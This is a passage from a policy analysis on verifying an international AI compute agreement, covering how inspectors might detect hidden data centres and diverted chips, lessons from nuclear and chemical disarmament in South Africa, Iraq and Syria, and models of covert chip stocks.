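Cooling and other overheads would add 20% to 50% to the power draw. The Federation of American Scientists' report concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may sit inside existing buildings or cities and lack the usual features. Satellites therefore have a good chance of finding the largest stock in the table, a modest chance of finding the middle one, and almost no chance of finding the smallest. A stock of Huawei chips would be easier to spot than an equal stock of smuggled Nvidia chips, since it needs about two and a half times the power.

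### Who would do the looking

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each a set of similar methods that could in principle check a whole deal on its own. The table shows how each layer would deal with hidden data centres. It combines the two layers that rely on devices outside the chips (network taps and power sensors) because neither can detect a building where it hasn't been installed, and both need the same extra help.

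| Layer | How it deals with hidden data centres | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips refuse to run forbidden work, wherever they are | Somebody has to find the chip factories and older chips first |
| Devices outside the chips (two layers) | Inspectors follow chips from factory to scrapyard, or sealed servers refuse forbidden work | Chips already sold are hard to trace |
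| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report the site | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff contradict each other or give something away | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

Only the last three layers are ways to search for a site. The technical layers are intended to prevent hidden chips from existing or being useful, and Baker and colleagues expect the hardware for those layers to remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. The search would therefore rely mostly on people in the first years of a deal. Baker and colleagues consider this feasible because whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology.

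Baker and colleagues list satellites as a supplement to their six layers, along with supplier records, open-source research and inspections of suspect sites, because a determined government could get around them. They argue that avoiding one method tends to expose a cheat to another. A government that put a data centre underwater to escape satellites might need one of the few companies with experience of building them, and that company's staff could talk. Less exotic hiding places would probably still cost more and involve more accomplices than an ordinary building, which is a good reason to continue satellite monitoring even if it never finds anything.

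A hidden hall inside a declared data centre needs a different kind of check, because the site would have power lines and cooling towers anyway. Nuclear inspectors check for hidden rooms and pipes by verifying a facility's design and visiting during construction, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

A whistleblower programme would have to let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared. A technician who works in a building that isn't on the list would then know that it is undeclared. Baker and colleagues also suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings with the other side's verifiers, so that an employer could not easily silence its staff. Interviews can draw information from people who do not mean to reveal it, and limiting the questions to an agreed list would protect other secrets. Better lie detectors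 would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

The case for these methods is that large AI projects need many people. Published papers name 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out construction and maintenance workers.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how loyal those people are. Suppose 287 people know about a covert project and each has a 1% chance per year of telling the other side. They would produce almost three reports a year, and the project would probably come to light within months. If the chance is 0.1% each, the rate falls to 0.29 reports a year. With 30 carefully vetted people at 0.1%, it is 0.03 a year, and the project has an 86% chance of going five years without a leak. Nobody knows which of these figures is closest, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness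 of all three personnel layers unclear. They also expect AI systems to take over some engineering work, which would leave fewer people who could leak, although a project would probably still need managers, builders and maintenance staff.

The layers of detection would also be less independent than they look. If whistleblowers, interviewers and spies each independently exposed projects at a rate of 0.2 a year, the combined rate would be 0.6 a year. But a government that isolates and watches its staff would lower all three rates at the same time. Power and supplier data would be a useful check because they do not depend on anyone choosing to talk.

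### What open-source search finds today

Nobody has published a test of how well a government could find a covert AI data centre. The closest evidence comes from public researchers, who have tried to list the world's AI data centres and estimated what share they found.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 501 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. The researchers found them through automated web searches, existing lists and company announcements, and included only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. They estimated, from chip production and sales, that they had found 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity. They did much better on famous projects, finding about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

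That dataset's web page, Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, now directs readers to a newer database that uses satellite images and building permits. The first version, in November 2025, covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's delivered compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 the database had 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In December Epoch AI estimated the share at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. These shares depend on an estimate of the world's total compute, which Epoch AI takes from its own data on chip sales.

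Epoch usually starts with an announcement, a news story or a social media post and then looks for the building, so the 46% is not the chance of finding a covert site. For example, the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, including in Madison County. That report was the only reason Epoch's analysts had to look there. They scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

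Epoch is a small organisation that mostly uses public sources and does not try to find every data centre. It gives priority to big sites and largely leaves out those that opened before 2024. Even so, its analysts sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, they came across new sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

A government could search far more systematically. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million. The United States also has its own satellites and could skip most of the empty land. It would be harder to tell data centres from thousands of factories and warehouses, and then to get inspectors into the few that look suspicious.

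Gaps between images are a smaller problem. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that charts Epoch's data, marks each date someone looked at a site and describes the line between marks as inference. Epoch's timeline for Horinger has no entry between June 2025 and March 2026. Nine months is long enough to move chips or finish a training run, but a large new building takes longer to put up and would still be there in later images.

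### Differences between countries

Searching public sources works best in the United States. The five largest sites by compute in the Epoch AI database are all American, and together they hold about 4.4 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all the compute that China can use. Searching works better there partly because local governments often publish permits online. Data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the number of generators, the owner and even the building plans. Rules on publishing such documents vary widely elsewhere.

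Epoch has a lower size threshold for foreign sites, to make its database more balanced. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another large campus in Inner Mongolia, with about 123,000 H100e. It and Horinger together have about 204,000 H100e, or 11% of ChinaTalk's median estimate for compute inside China. Epoch says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips at the VNET campus. Under a deal, inspectors who found an undeclared site would also need to establish whose it was, to determine whether a government or a private company had cheated.

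Pilz and colleagues attributed about 75% of the performance in their dataset to the United States and 15% to China, and thought these shares were broadly representative of the world. They suspected that Chinese owners had become more secretive, but did not think this had affected the dataset's coverage.

The difference probably favours Beijing in a search that relies on public records. An American company would find it hard to build a large site without leaving a trail of permits, planning objections and local news stories. Such records might be less useful for finding a covert project run by the American government, which could put the site on a military base and classify the paperwork.

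Small data centres are hard to find in every country. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Some bigger buildings are difficult too. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space. More efficient chips would make hidden sites harder to find, as Scher and Thiergart warned, but this may happen more slowly than they assumed. Pilz and colleagues found that leading systems' computation per watt rose by about 34% a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a covert stock rebuilt with new chips after five years would still need nearly a quarter of its original power to do the same computation, not a tenth.

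### What finding nothing shows

If a thorough search finds no covert project for several years, analysts should become more confident that none exists. The numbers in the example below are illustrative, because nobody has measured a detection rate for covert AI projects.

Suppose the analysts start with a 30% belief that the other party has a covert project, and that they would find an existing project at a rate of 0.5 a year. Imagine 100 countries in this position, of which 30 have a project and 70 do not. After a year, the search will have exposed about 12 of the 30. That leaves 18 hidden projects among 88 countries where the search has found nothing, so the belief for any one of them falls to about 21%. In general, if *p* is the starting belief, *r* is the detection rate and *t* is the number of years without a find,

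*belief after t years = p × e^(−rt) ÷ (p × e^(−rt) + 1 − p)*

This assumes that the search could find any project eventually. If a fifth of possible projects were so small or well protected that the search would never find them, six of the 30 projects would stay hidden, and the belief could not fall below 6 ÷ 76, or about 8%, even after decades without a find.

| Years without a find | Belief if the search can find every project | Belief if it can never find a fifth of them |
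|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 21% | 23% |
| 3 | 9% | 14% |
| 5 | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 8% |

In the first column, the belief drops below 5% after a little over four years. A government that wants 95% confidence could then set its upper limit on the covert stock at zero, for as long as it trusted the assumptions. In the second column, the belief levels off at 8%, so the government could never set the limit at zero. The limit would instead be the size that five in eight of the remaining projects exceed, because five-eighths of 8% is 5%. That might still be well below the dangerous stock, since the projects that a search can never find are likely to be small. A proper calculation would use detection rates that vary with project size.

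If the search found nothing for several years, the analysts still could not tell which column they were in. If the search could find every project, but only at a rate of 0.25 a year, the belief after five years would be 11%, almost the same as the 10% in the second column. After ten years the two would be 3% and 8%, but the analysts would still have only the lack of finds to go on. They would learn more by testing the search. For example, a government could ask a team to find some of the government's own unannounced data centres without inside help. Baker and colleagues call for experts to attack verification methods in this way before anyone relies on them.

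The floor also depends on the analysts' starting belief. It is about 2% if they start at 10% and about 17% if they start at 50%. Two governments could therefore agree on everything the search found and still disagree about whether to trust each other.

The formula also leaves out projects that start later. If a party without a covert project has a 3% chance of starting one each year, the estimated probability that it has one levels off at about 6%, even when the search can find every project. This is one reason to keep searching after years of finding nothing. Finding nothing is also not evidence in years when nobody is looking, so a government that stops funding searches should stop lowering its estimate.

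### Many small clusters instead of one large site

A covert project could be spread across many sites. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 100,000 chips split among 20 sites would still draw about 6 MW per site. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a much more scattered network, in which thousands of small clusters each process different parts of the training data and combine their results over the internet.

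Such clusters would leave few signs for satellites to detect. Chips totalling 16 H100e, the most that MIRI's draft agreement lets an owner keep unregistered, draw roughly 14 to 34 kilowatts at the rates in the table above, about as much as 12 to 30 American homes. A cluster that size could fit in an ordinary building, with no need for a new substation or land clearing.

The draft agreement already banned training spread across small clusters, since it covers any chips that work together over a network. But an inspector who found one small cluster could not easily show that it belonged to a larger project, and the owner could deny it. To avoid catching ordinary people, MIRI had also set a connection speed threshold of 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than almost any home connection. Developers used to consider home internet speeds impractically slow for training. The April 2026 summary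 concluded, based on newer research and a purpose-built simulator, that the definition needed to change.

The new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI, this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and require five times as many clusters. More clusters would mean more purchases, rented rooms and people, and so more chances to be caught. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its exact size, because the figures come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales that nobody has tried, and the full report had not appeared when MIRI posted the summary.

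MIRI concludes that a cheat would be highly unlikely to keep such a network secret, for three reasons. First, governments would locate most existing chips at the start of the deal, leaving few for anyone to collect in secret. Second, whistleblowers would have legal protection and rewards, and the network would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of clusters. Third, inspectors could visit suspect clusters and look for evidence that links them to the rest.

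For a frontier-scale project, the number of clusters is the strongest part of this argument. Suppose there are 10,000 clusters, and the authorities have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of noticing each one. They would find about one a year. If one find in ten led investigators to the rest of the network, the detection rate for the whole project would be 0.1 a year, which is too low to be reassuring. If every find did, the rate would be 1 a year, and the project would probably last less than a year. Detection of the whole project therefore depends heavily on whether investigators can follow up the first discovery by establishing who bought the chips, who pays the rent, who services the machines and where the data goes. With only 20 inspections a year in each country, they would also need good leads.

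The lower registration threshold makes enforcement easier because any unregistered cluster above it is a violation, and inspectors can act without first proving what it was computing. A cluster just below the threshold still looks legal, and a technician who maintains one in a rented room may not know that it is part of a larger project. A whistleblower programme would have to reach these technicians as well as the engineers who know the whole plan, and tell the technicians what to look for.

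Baker and colleagues also think that inspections aimed at large sites would struggle to detect scattered training, but that whistleblowers and checks on where each chip goes could still work. Training spread over thousands of consumer devices would escape the verification layers that focus on AI chips, but they say it would probably involve many accomplices.

None of this helps much against a run just above the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a handful of people could look after all the chips it needs. MIRI's confident conclusion is about frontier-scale training and shouldn't be applied to every run the draft forbids.

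## How fast inspectors closed the gaps in nuclear and chemical disarmament

The best evidence of how quickly inspectors find hidden stocks comes from past international searches for undeclared weapons and weapons materials. In South Africa, inspectors accepted the most important part of the country's declaration after about two years. They still had open questions after twelve years in Iraq and eleven in Syria.

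These cases are few and differ a lot. Kelley (2023), who worked as an inspector in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, compares the three in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. He warns against assuming that inspectors could repeat these successes elsewhere, because the mandates, field conditions and teams had so little in common.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors do a sum much like the chip balance, but they have to weigh and analyse material instead of counting it. The remainder is called material unaccounted for:

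*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

At a plant that handles uranium or plutonium as gas, liquid or powder, the measured amount almost never matches the records exactly, because some material sticks to pipes and filters or leaves in the waste. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, estimates that the country's weapons programme received 478 kg of highly enriched uranium and lost about 6 kg of it.

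Scales and chemical tests also have errors, and these grow with the amount a plant handles. A plant that processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% would have an error of 80 kg at one standard deviation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. The plant's books would show a shortfall of more than 8 kg in about 46% of years if nothing were stolen, and in 50% of years if someone took 8 kg. Inspectors at a large plant therefore need cameras, seals and operating records as well as measurements.

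### South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and made the uranium core for a seventh before ending the programme in 1989. It took the weapons apart, melted down the uranium and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. On 30 October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, which did not mention that some of the uranium had come from bombs. Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, argued that the treaty covers only what a country does after joining, so South Africa did not have to reveal a programme it had already ended.

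The IAEA had to find out whether South Africa's list of its nuclear material was complete. Inspectors could weigh the uranium that South Africa showed them, but to know whether any was missing, they had to work out how much the Pilot Enrichment Plant had made between 1978 and 1989.

Inspectors first tried to balance the uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb work, by comparing how much went into the enrichment plant with how much came out. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. The plant splits it into a small amount with much more uranium-235 and a large amount of depleted uranium with less, so the totals should match, apart from losses. But the operators thought the depleted uranium was nearly worthless and never measured it carefully, and it held far more uranium-235 than the bomb material did.

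Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, published the figures behind this problem. The plant left 370,643 kg of depleted uranium, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456% and an error of 0.071 percentage points at one standard deviation. That gives

*uranium-235 in the depleted uranium = 370,643 kg × 0.456% ≈ 1,690 kg*

*error = 370,643 kg × 0.071% ≈ 263 kg*

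South Africa published an uncertainty of 526 kg (two standard deviations). Cochran calculated that the plant should have put about 758 kg of uranium-235 into bomb-usable material, so the uncertainty was more than two-thirds of the quantity inspectors wanted to know.

South African officials said that the uncertainty was over five times the actual discrepancy, from which Cochran inferred that 88 to 105 kg was missing from the books. That was enough for about two bombs of the South African type or, by his figures, seven or eight of a more efficient design that the country had been researching. Cochran also pointed out that better measurements of the depleted uranium could just as easily widen the gap as close it.

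The IAEA therefore also estimated from operating records how much the plant could have made. Safeguards rules required South Africa to keep its records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), they included the plant's operating settings, the availability of its separation stages and, from 1980, its electricity consumption. The team did not use the plant's own annual figures for material unaccounted for, which were too uncertain because managers had been unwilling to interrupt production to measure what was inside the equipment.

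*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews with former inspectors by PNNL, an American government laboratory, describes how inspectors reconstructed 15 years of operations with hand calculators. They also took samples of the records to forensic experts, including the FBI, who confirmed the dates from the ink and other evidence. The inspector who estimated the plant's output told PNNL that he did not know the declared figure until he had given his own. This precaution kept him from adjusting his assumptions to match the declared figure.

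In September 1992, ten months after inspections began, the IAEA reported apparent discrepancies at both of South Africa's enrichment plants. CIA director James Woolsey still had "some concerns" about the country's declaration in February 1993, after about 80 inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium*. By September 1993, 22 months after the declaration, inspectors had made 22 trips and more than 150 inspections. In *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared bomb-usable uranium was consistent with what the plant that made it could have produced.

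A closer look at the plant's records, especially those for uranium recovered after it shut down, had reduced the discrepancy to a size that normal errors could explain, though not to zero. Cochran still argued the following year that only South Africa knew for sure whether it had hidden anything.

The gap at the other plant, which made reactor fuel, took longer to close because the IAEA gave it lower priority. By early 1995 inspectors had modelled the plant's operation day by day and found the cause, according to *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud* by von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos. For one period the accounts had used assumed values for the uranium-235 going into storage with the depleted uranium, while the operating logs recorded much more. Samples showed that the logs were right, so most of the gap was a bookkeeping error.

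Smaller questions took years longer to settle. Inspectors had to measure traces of uranium in thousands of waste drums, work that Albright says added relatively little to the declared stock. Only in its statement for 2010 did the IAEA first conclude that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. But that conclusion also required an additional agreement, which the country adopted only in 2002, so the 19 years are not a fair measure of how long the search took.

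The inspectors were much slower to learn about the weapons. In 1992 they acted on a tip and visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert. They found a metal building with a large concrete ramp on its floor, which their hosts said the air force used as a store and workshop. The IAEA reported no evidence of nuclear testing there, and no test had in fact taken place. But South Africa had drilled two test shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s. According to Stumpf, it put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them in 1987, apparently the same building the inspectors had entered.

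They did suspect a weapons programme, because South Africa had made far more bomb-usable uranium than its research reactor needed. President F. W. de Klerk confirmed it on 24 March 1993, the day after officials had finished destroying most of the programme's documents. Inspectors could still check the identification numbers on the remaining bomb parts against each weapon's log book, and the numbers matched. Kelley's first lesson for future inspections is to destroy no evidence before a thorough analysis.

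### Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to disarm. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new UN commission handled chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Kelley describes these inspections as confrontational and the Iraqi government as highly uncooperative.

Even so, the first discoveries came quickly. Iraq denied having a nuclear weapons programme in April. In late June inspectors photographed trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a site while guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted in July that it had been enriching uranium. In September inspectors found documents on bomb design, and Iraqi forces held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days, trying to get the papers back. In about five months, inspectors had exposed the core of a nuclear programme that foreign intelligence agencies had largely missed.

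Inspectors took more than four years to uncover Iraq's biological programme. The UN commission got its best lead from foreign suppliers, whose records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. That was far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons.

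Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so within two weeks it handed over more than half a million pages of documents stored at a chicken farm and blamed him for hiding them. It also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had begun a crash effort to make a nuclear bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA inspection.

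Supplier records had already led the inspectors to the biological programme, but the defection got them the documents and a fuller admission. One such defection in a little over four years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any constant rate from about 0.006 to 1.3 a year, so analysts can learn almost nothing from it about how often insiders would expose a covert AI project.

Kamel also told UN officials that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, but the inspectors could not confirm this. Iraq had destroyed many of them secretly that summer, against the UN's rules and without keeping proper records. To work out what was left, inspectors had to dig up fragments and compare them with documents. This worked best for imported long-range missiles, where they accounted for 817 of 819, and less well for warheads, propellant and chemical agents.

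The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, reported that an Iraqi air force document recorded about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs used in the war with Iran than Iraq had declared. The missing bombs could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and Blix said the inspectors had to treat them as unaccounted for. The nuclear accounting was more complete. By late 1997 the IAEA had a coherent picture of Iraq's old nuclear programme, and in 2003, once Iraq was cooperating, it thoroughly documented that no nuclear programme remained, according to Kelley.

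The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Their survey team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Troops found old, degraded chemical shells but no active arsenal. The gaps in Iraq's accounting had come mostly from lies, secret destruction and poor records. For over a decade, outsiders could not tell whether the gaps meant a hidden stockpile, and the American and British governments cited them as a reason for war.

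### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, while the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty. The last of the declared stock left the country in June 2014, eight months after the formal declaration and during a civil war.

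The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to check whether the declaration was complete. Syria amended it at least 17 times in the following years, adding, among other things, a plant for making the toxin ricin and several research sites. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, partly because impurities in the sarin matched the ingredients that Syria had declared. Syria must therefore have kept some of its old stock or made more, and the attack was the first proof of this, three and a half years after the declaration.

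By late 2024 the OPCW's team had raised 26 questions about Syria's declaration and resolved seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. The war made many sites dangerous to visit, and from 2021 Syria held up the team's work by refusing a visa to one of its experts. The government fell in December 2024 and the new one promised to cooperate, but in 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 additional sites might have been involved in the programme.

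### Cooperation, access and records

The table compares the three cases, measuring times from each country's first declaration.

| | South Africa | Iraq | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| First declaration | October 1991 | April 1991 | October 2013 |
| Cooperation | Extensive, but hid its past weapons until 1993 | Little until 2003 | Partial until the government fell |
| Access | Every site that inspectors asked to see | Often obstructed, and none for almost four years | Limited by war and visa refusals |
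| Records | 15 years of plant logs | Hidden until 1995 or destroyed | Incomplete |
| Late discovery | Six dismantled bombs, after 17 months | Filled biological weapons, after more than 4 years | Sarin attack, after 3.5 years |
| Time to settle the main question | 22 months | 6 to 12 years for nuclear, over 13 for chemical | Unsettled after 11 years |

Good records seem to matter about as much as cooperation. South Africa cooperated fully on its uranium, but inspectors could check its production only because it had kept logs for longer than the rules required. Iraq was much more helpful by early 2003, but nobody could recreate the records of what it had destroyed 12 years earlier.

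South Africa is probably a best case for AI, because the country had already given up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it. Stumpf says the government offered inspectors visits "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". The United States and China would still be rivals under an AI deal, and each would have a reason to keep some of its chips. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, even South Africa's government had feared that revealing its weapons earlier would lead to confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. A party that discovers undeclared chips after signing a deal might keep quiet for the same reason.

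Declarations can also reveal things that good intelligence has missed. Western agencies knew a lot about Libya's dealings with the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. But when Libya gave up its programme in 2003, they were surprised to learn that the network had supplied instructions for building a bomb, Kelley writes.

North Korea is at the other extreme. The IAEA tried to verify the country's declaration in 1992. It found discrepancies and asked to inspect two more sites, but North Korea refused, and the agency never established whether the declaration was complete. A country can block verification indefinitely if it accepts the political consequences.

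### Where chips differ from weapons materials

Chips are easier to account for than uranium because inspectors can count them, which avoids the chemical measurement errors behind the 526 kg uncertainty in South Africa. Chips also have serial numbers, as the South African bomb parts did. The closest precedent is Iraq's imported missiles, where inspectors failed to account for two of 819, or about 0.24%. The same share of 3 million H100e would be about 7,300 H100e, slightly more than needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a year. But the inspectors took about six years to get that far, with only 819 missiles to trace.

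Old and broken chips may be hard to account for, as depleted uranium was in South Africa. Officials there kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the weapons programme because, the IAEA reports, they regarded it as ordinary metal. Owners have probably kept few records of dead chips too. Companies routinely delete old files, so governments that expect to sign a deal could reduce the problem now by ordering chip makers, data centres and scrap dealers to keep all their records.

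The blind method used to estimate South Africa's uranium output could also work for chip factories. Analysts could use a factory's wafer logs, equipment records and electricity use to calculate how many chips it could have made, and only then read the declaration. As in South Africa, they would need help from people who had worked in the factory, and forensic checks to confirm that nobody had rewritten the logs.

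Chips are easier to move than the factories that make bomb material, but bulkier than the material itself. South Africa's whole stock of more than 800 kg of highly enriched uranium would take up about 42 litres as solid metal, less than a suitcase. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so servers holding 25,000 H100s would weigh about 400 tonnes and fill dozens of trucks. A government can leave uranium in a vault until it wants a bomb, but chips are useful only while they draw power and give off heat.

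However, chips leave almost no physical evidence once they are moved. Inspectors in South Africa took environmental samples from suspect buildings because uranium work leaves traces that a laboratory can identify long afterwards. Impurities in the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun likewise linked it to a particular government's stock. By contrast, if a party removed its chips from an undeclared hall, inspectors might find cooling equipment and large power cables, but no physical trace of which chips had run there or for how long.

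Weapons materials also last much longer than chips. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so any that South Africa had hidden in 1991 would be just as dangerous now. Chips wear out and fall behind newer ones. If chip efficiency keeps improving by the 34% a year that Pilz and colleagues found, a chip hidden for 11 years would need about 25 times the power of a new one to do the same work. Better algorithms would partly offset this.

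The biggest difference with AI chips may be how much damage a party can do by cheating while inspectors are still working. South Africa's uranium was already in a vault when the IAEA started, so it did no harm that the investigation took 22 months. In the same time, a covert stock of 25,000 H100e could finish seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Finding the chips afterwards would not recover the trained models, which the party could have copied to other sites.

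## Models that combine the evidence over the years of a deal

Tracing, audits and searches each provide part of the evidence, but a government needs a single estimate of the other side's covert chip stock, revised every year. Nobody has produced one for a real deal. The closest is a forecast for Plan A's fictional deal, which gives estimates of how many chips China could divert and how long a secret project would need to do harm with them. A much simpler model, with only four possible sizes of covert stock, shows how an estimate should change as years pass without a discovery.

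### How many chips a diversion could take

*Covert AI Projects*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario, estimates that a competent Chinese diversion begun a year before the deal could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the deal starts (80% interval). This leaves roughly a one in ten chance that the share is above 1.4%. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e.

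The estimate assumes that China has a year's head start, which lets it buy chips through front companies or leave domestic chips off the books before anyone audits the factories. China would get fewer chips if it decided to cheat only on signing day, and probably more if it planned three years ahead. The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's tracing competently. The diversion counts as successful if it gives the United States no unambiguous evidence of a violation, so it could still leave an unexplained gap in the chip balance. The 1.5 million figure does not account for the chance that somebody finds the project after the deal has started.

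Other figures for Plan A's hidden chips look inconsistent with these only because they are in different units. The table converts each figure using the scenario's world total of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, which the AI Futures Project gave in a reply to a reader.

| Figure | Share of world compute | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80% interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario's cheating branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
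| Median diversion | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the 80% interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Chips that escape tracing, if the 1.5% is a share of the world's chips | 1.5% | 3 million |
| The same, if it is a share of China's chips and China has a tenth of the world's | 0.15% | 300,000 |

The 1.5% comes from Astral Codex Ten, which says that the planners can track down 98.5% of existing chips. It is probably the top of the interval, rounded up. The same article makes the much stronger claim that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be in monitored sites. If China had 20 million H100e and diverted 1.5 million, American auditors would have located only 92.5% of its stock. The supplement's estimate is a share of world compute, so the claim about all existing chips is safer to quote.

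The 500,000 H100e in the cheating branch was chosen for a story about one covert project. It is well within the paper's interval but is a third of the median, so a reader who takes it as the paper's best guess will underestimate the paper's view of what a competent cheat could get.

The interval estimates how much compute China could get by cheating, but not how likely it is to cheat. If American analysts thought there was a 30% chance of a diversion, they would put the chance of a covert stock above 2.8 million H100e at about 3% and the expected covert stock at around 450,000 H100e. Beijing would need a separate estimate for American diversion, because the United States could take chips from a much larger national stock, where 1.5 million H100e would be easier to hide.

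### How long the hidden chips would take to matter

According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners calculate that a covert project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A reader of the scenario found this hard to believe, because the deal stops the race about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. By the reader's account, the covert project in the cheating branch does not reach superintelligence until about 2044.

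The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress, and that the covert project has far less of it. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e go to AI research, which is 200 times the covert project's 500,000. If research speed were proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years to do a year of the world's work. In the branch, the project moves much faster than that. Its timing is close to what would follow if speed rose with the square root of compute, in which case a year of the world's work would take the project √200, or about 14, years. The square root is only an illustration and does not come from the supplement.

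| Covert stock (H100e) | Legal research compute for each hidden H100e | Years to do one year of the world's work, if speed is proportional | Years under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 500 | 500 | 22 |
| 500,000 | 200 | 200 | 14 |
| 1.5 million | 67 | 67 | 8 |
| 2.8 million | 36 | 36 | 6 |

Under the square-root rule, a covert project with the median diversion would catch up in eight years and one with the largest in six, both before the scenario's deal hands power to trusted AIs in 2040. So the reassuring estimate of "more than a decade" depends heavily on the covert stock being nearer 500,000 than 1.5 million, or on compute mattering more than the square root implies. Published research would shorten these times, and discovery would end some projects early.

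The planners also think covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated the programming work at AI companies, because a cheat could then use its hidden chips to run AI researchers. A deal that begins a year before that automation, as in the scenario, looks very good to them, and a much earlier one looks even better.

### A model of size and time

The section on searching for undeclared data centres used a single detection rate to show how the estimated chance that a covert project exists falls when a search finds nothing. But large projects are easier to find than small ones. A model with a separate detection rate for each project size also shows how the likely size changes.

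The beliefs and rates below are invented. The analysts start with a 70% belief that there is no covert stock, 15% that there is one of 100,000 H100e, 10% that there is one of 500,000 and 5% that there is one of 2 million. Their expected covert stock is therefore

*0.15 × 100,000 + 0.10 × 500,000 + 0.05 × 2,000,000 = 165,000 H100e*

They think they would find the smallest project at a rate of 0.1 a year, the middle one at 0.3 and the largest at 1.0. Power use gives a rough reason for the differences. If the chips used as much power per H100e as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, 100,000 H100e would need 85 megawatts before cooling, while 2 million would need 1.7 gigawatts, almost twice what Colossus 2 draws. A government could spread the 2 million over 20 sites of 100,000. If each site were found independently at a rate of 0.1 a year, and finding one exposed the rest, the rate for the whole project would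 be 2 a year. The model uses 1.0 because the same secrecy would protect all 20 sites.

Each year without a find lowers the weight of every size that the search might have found:

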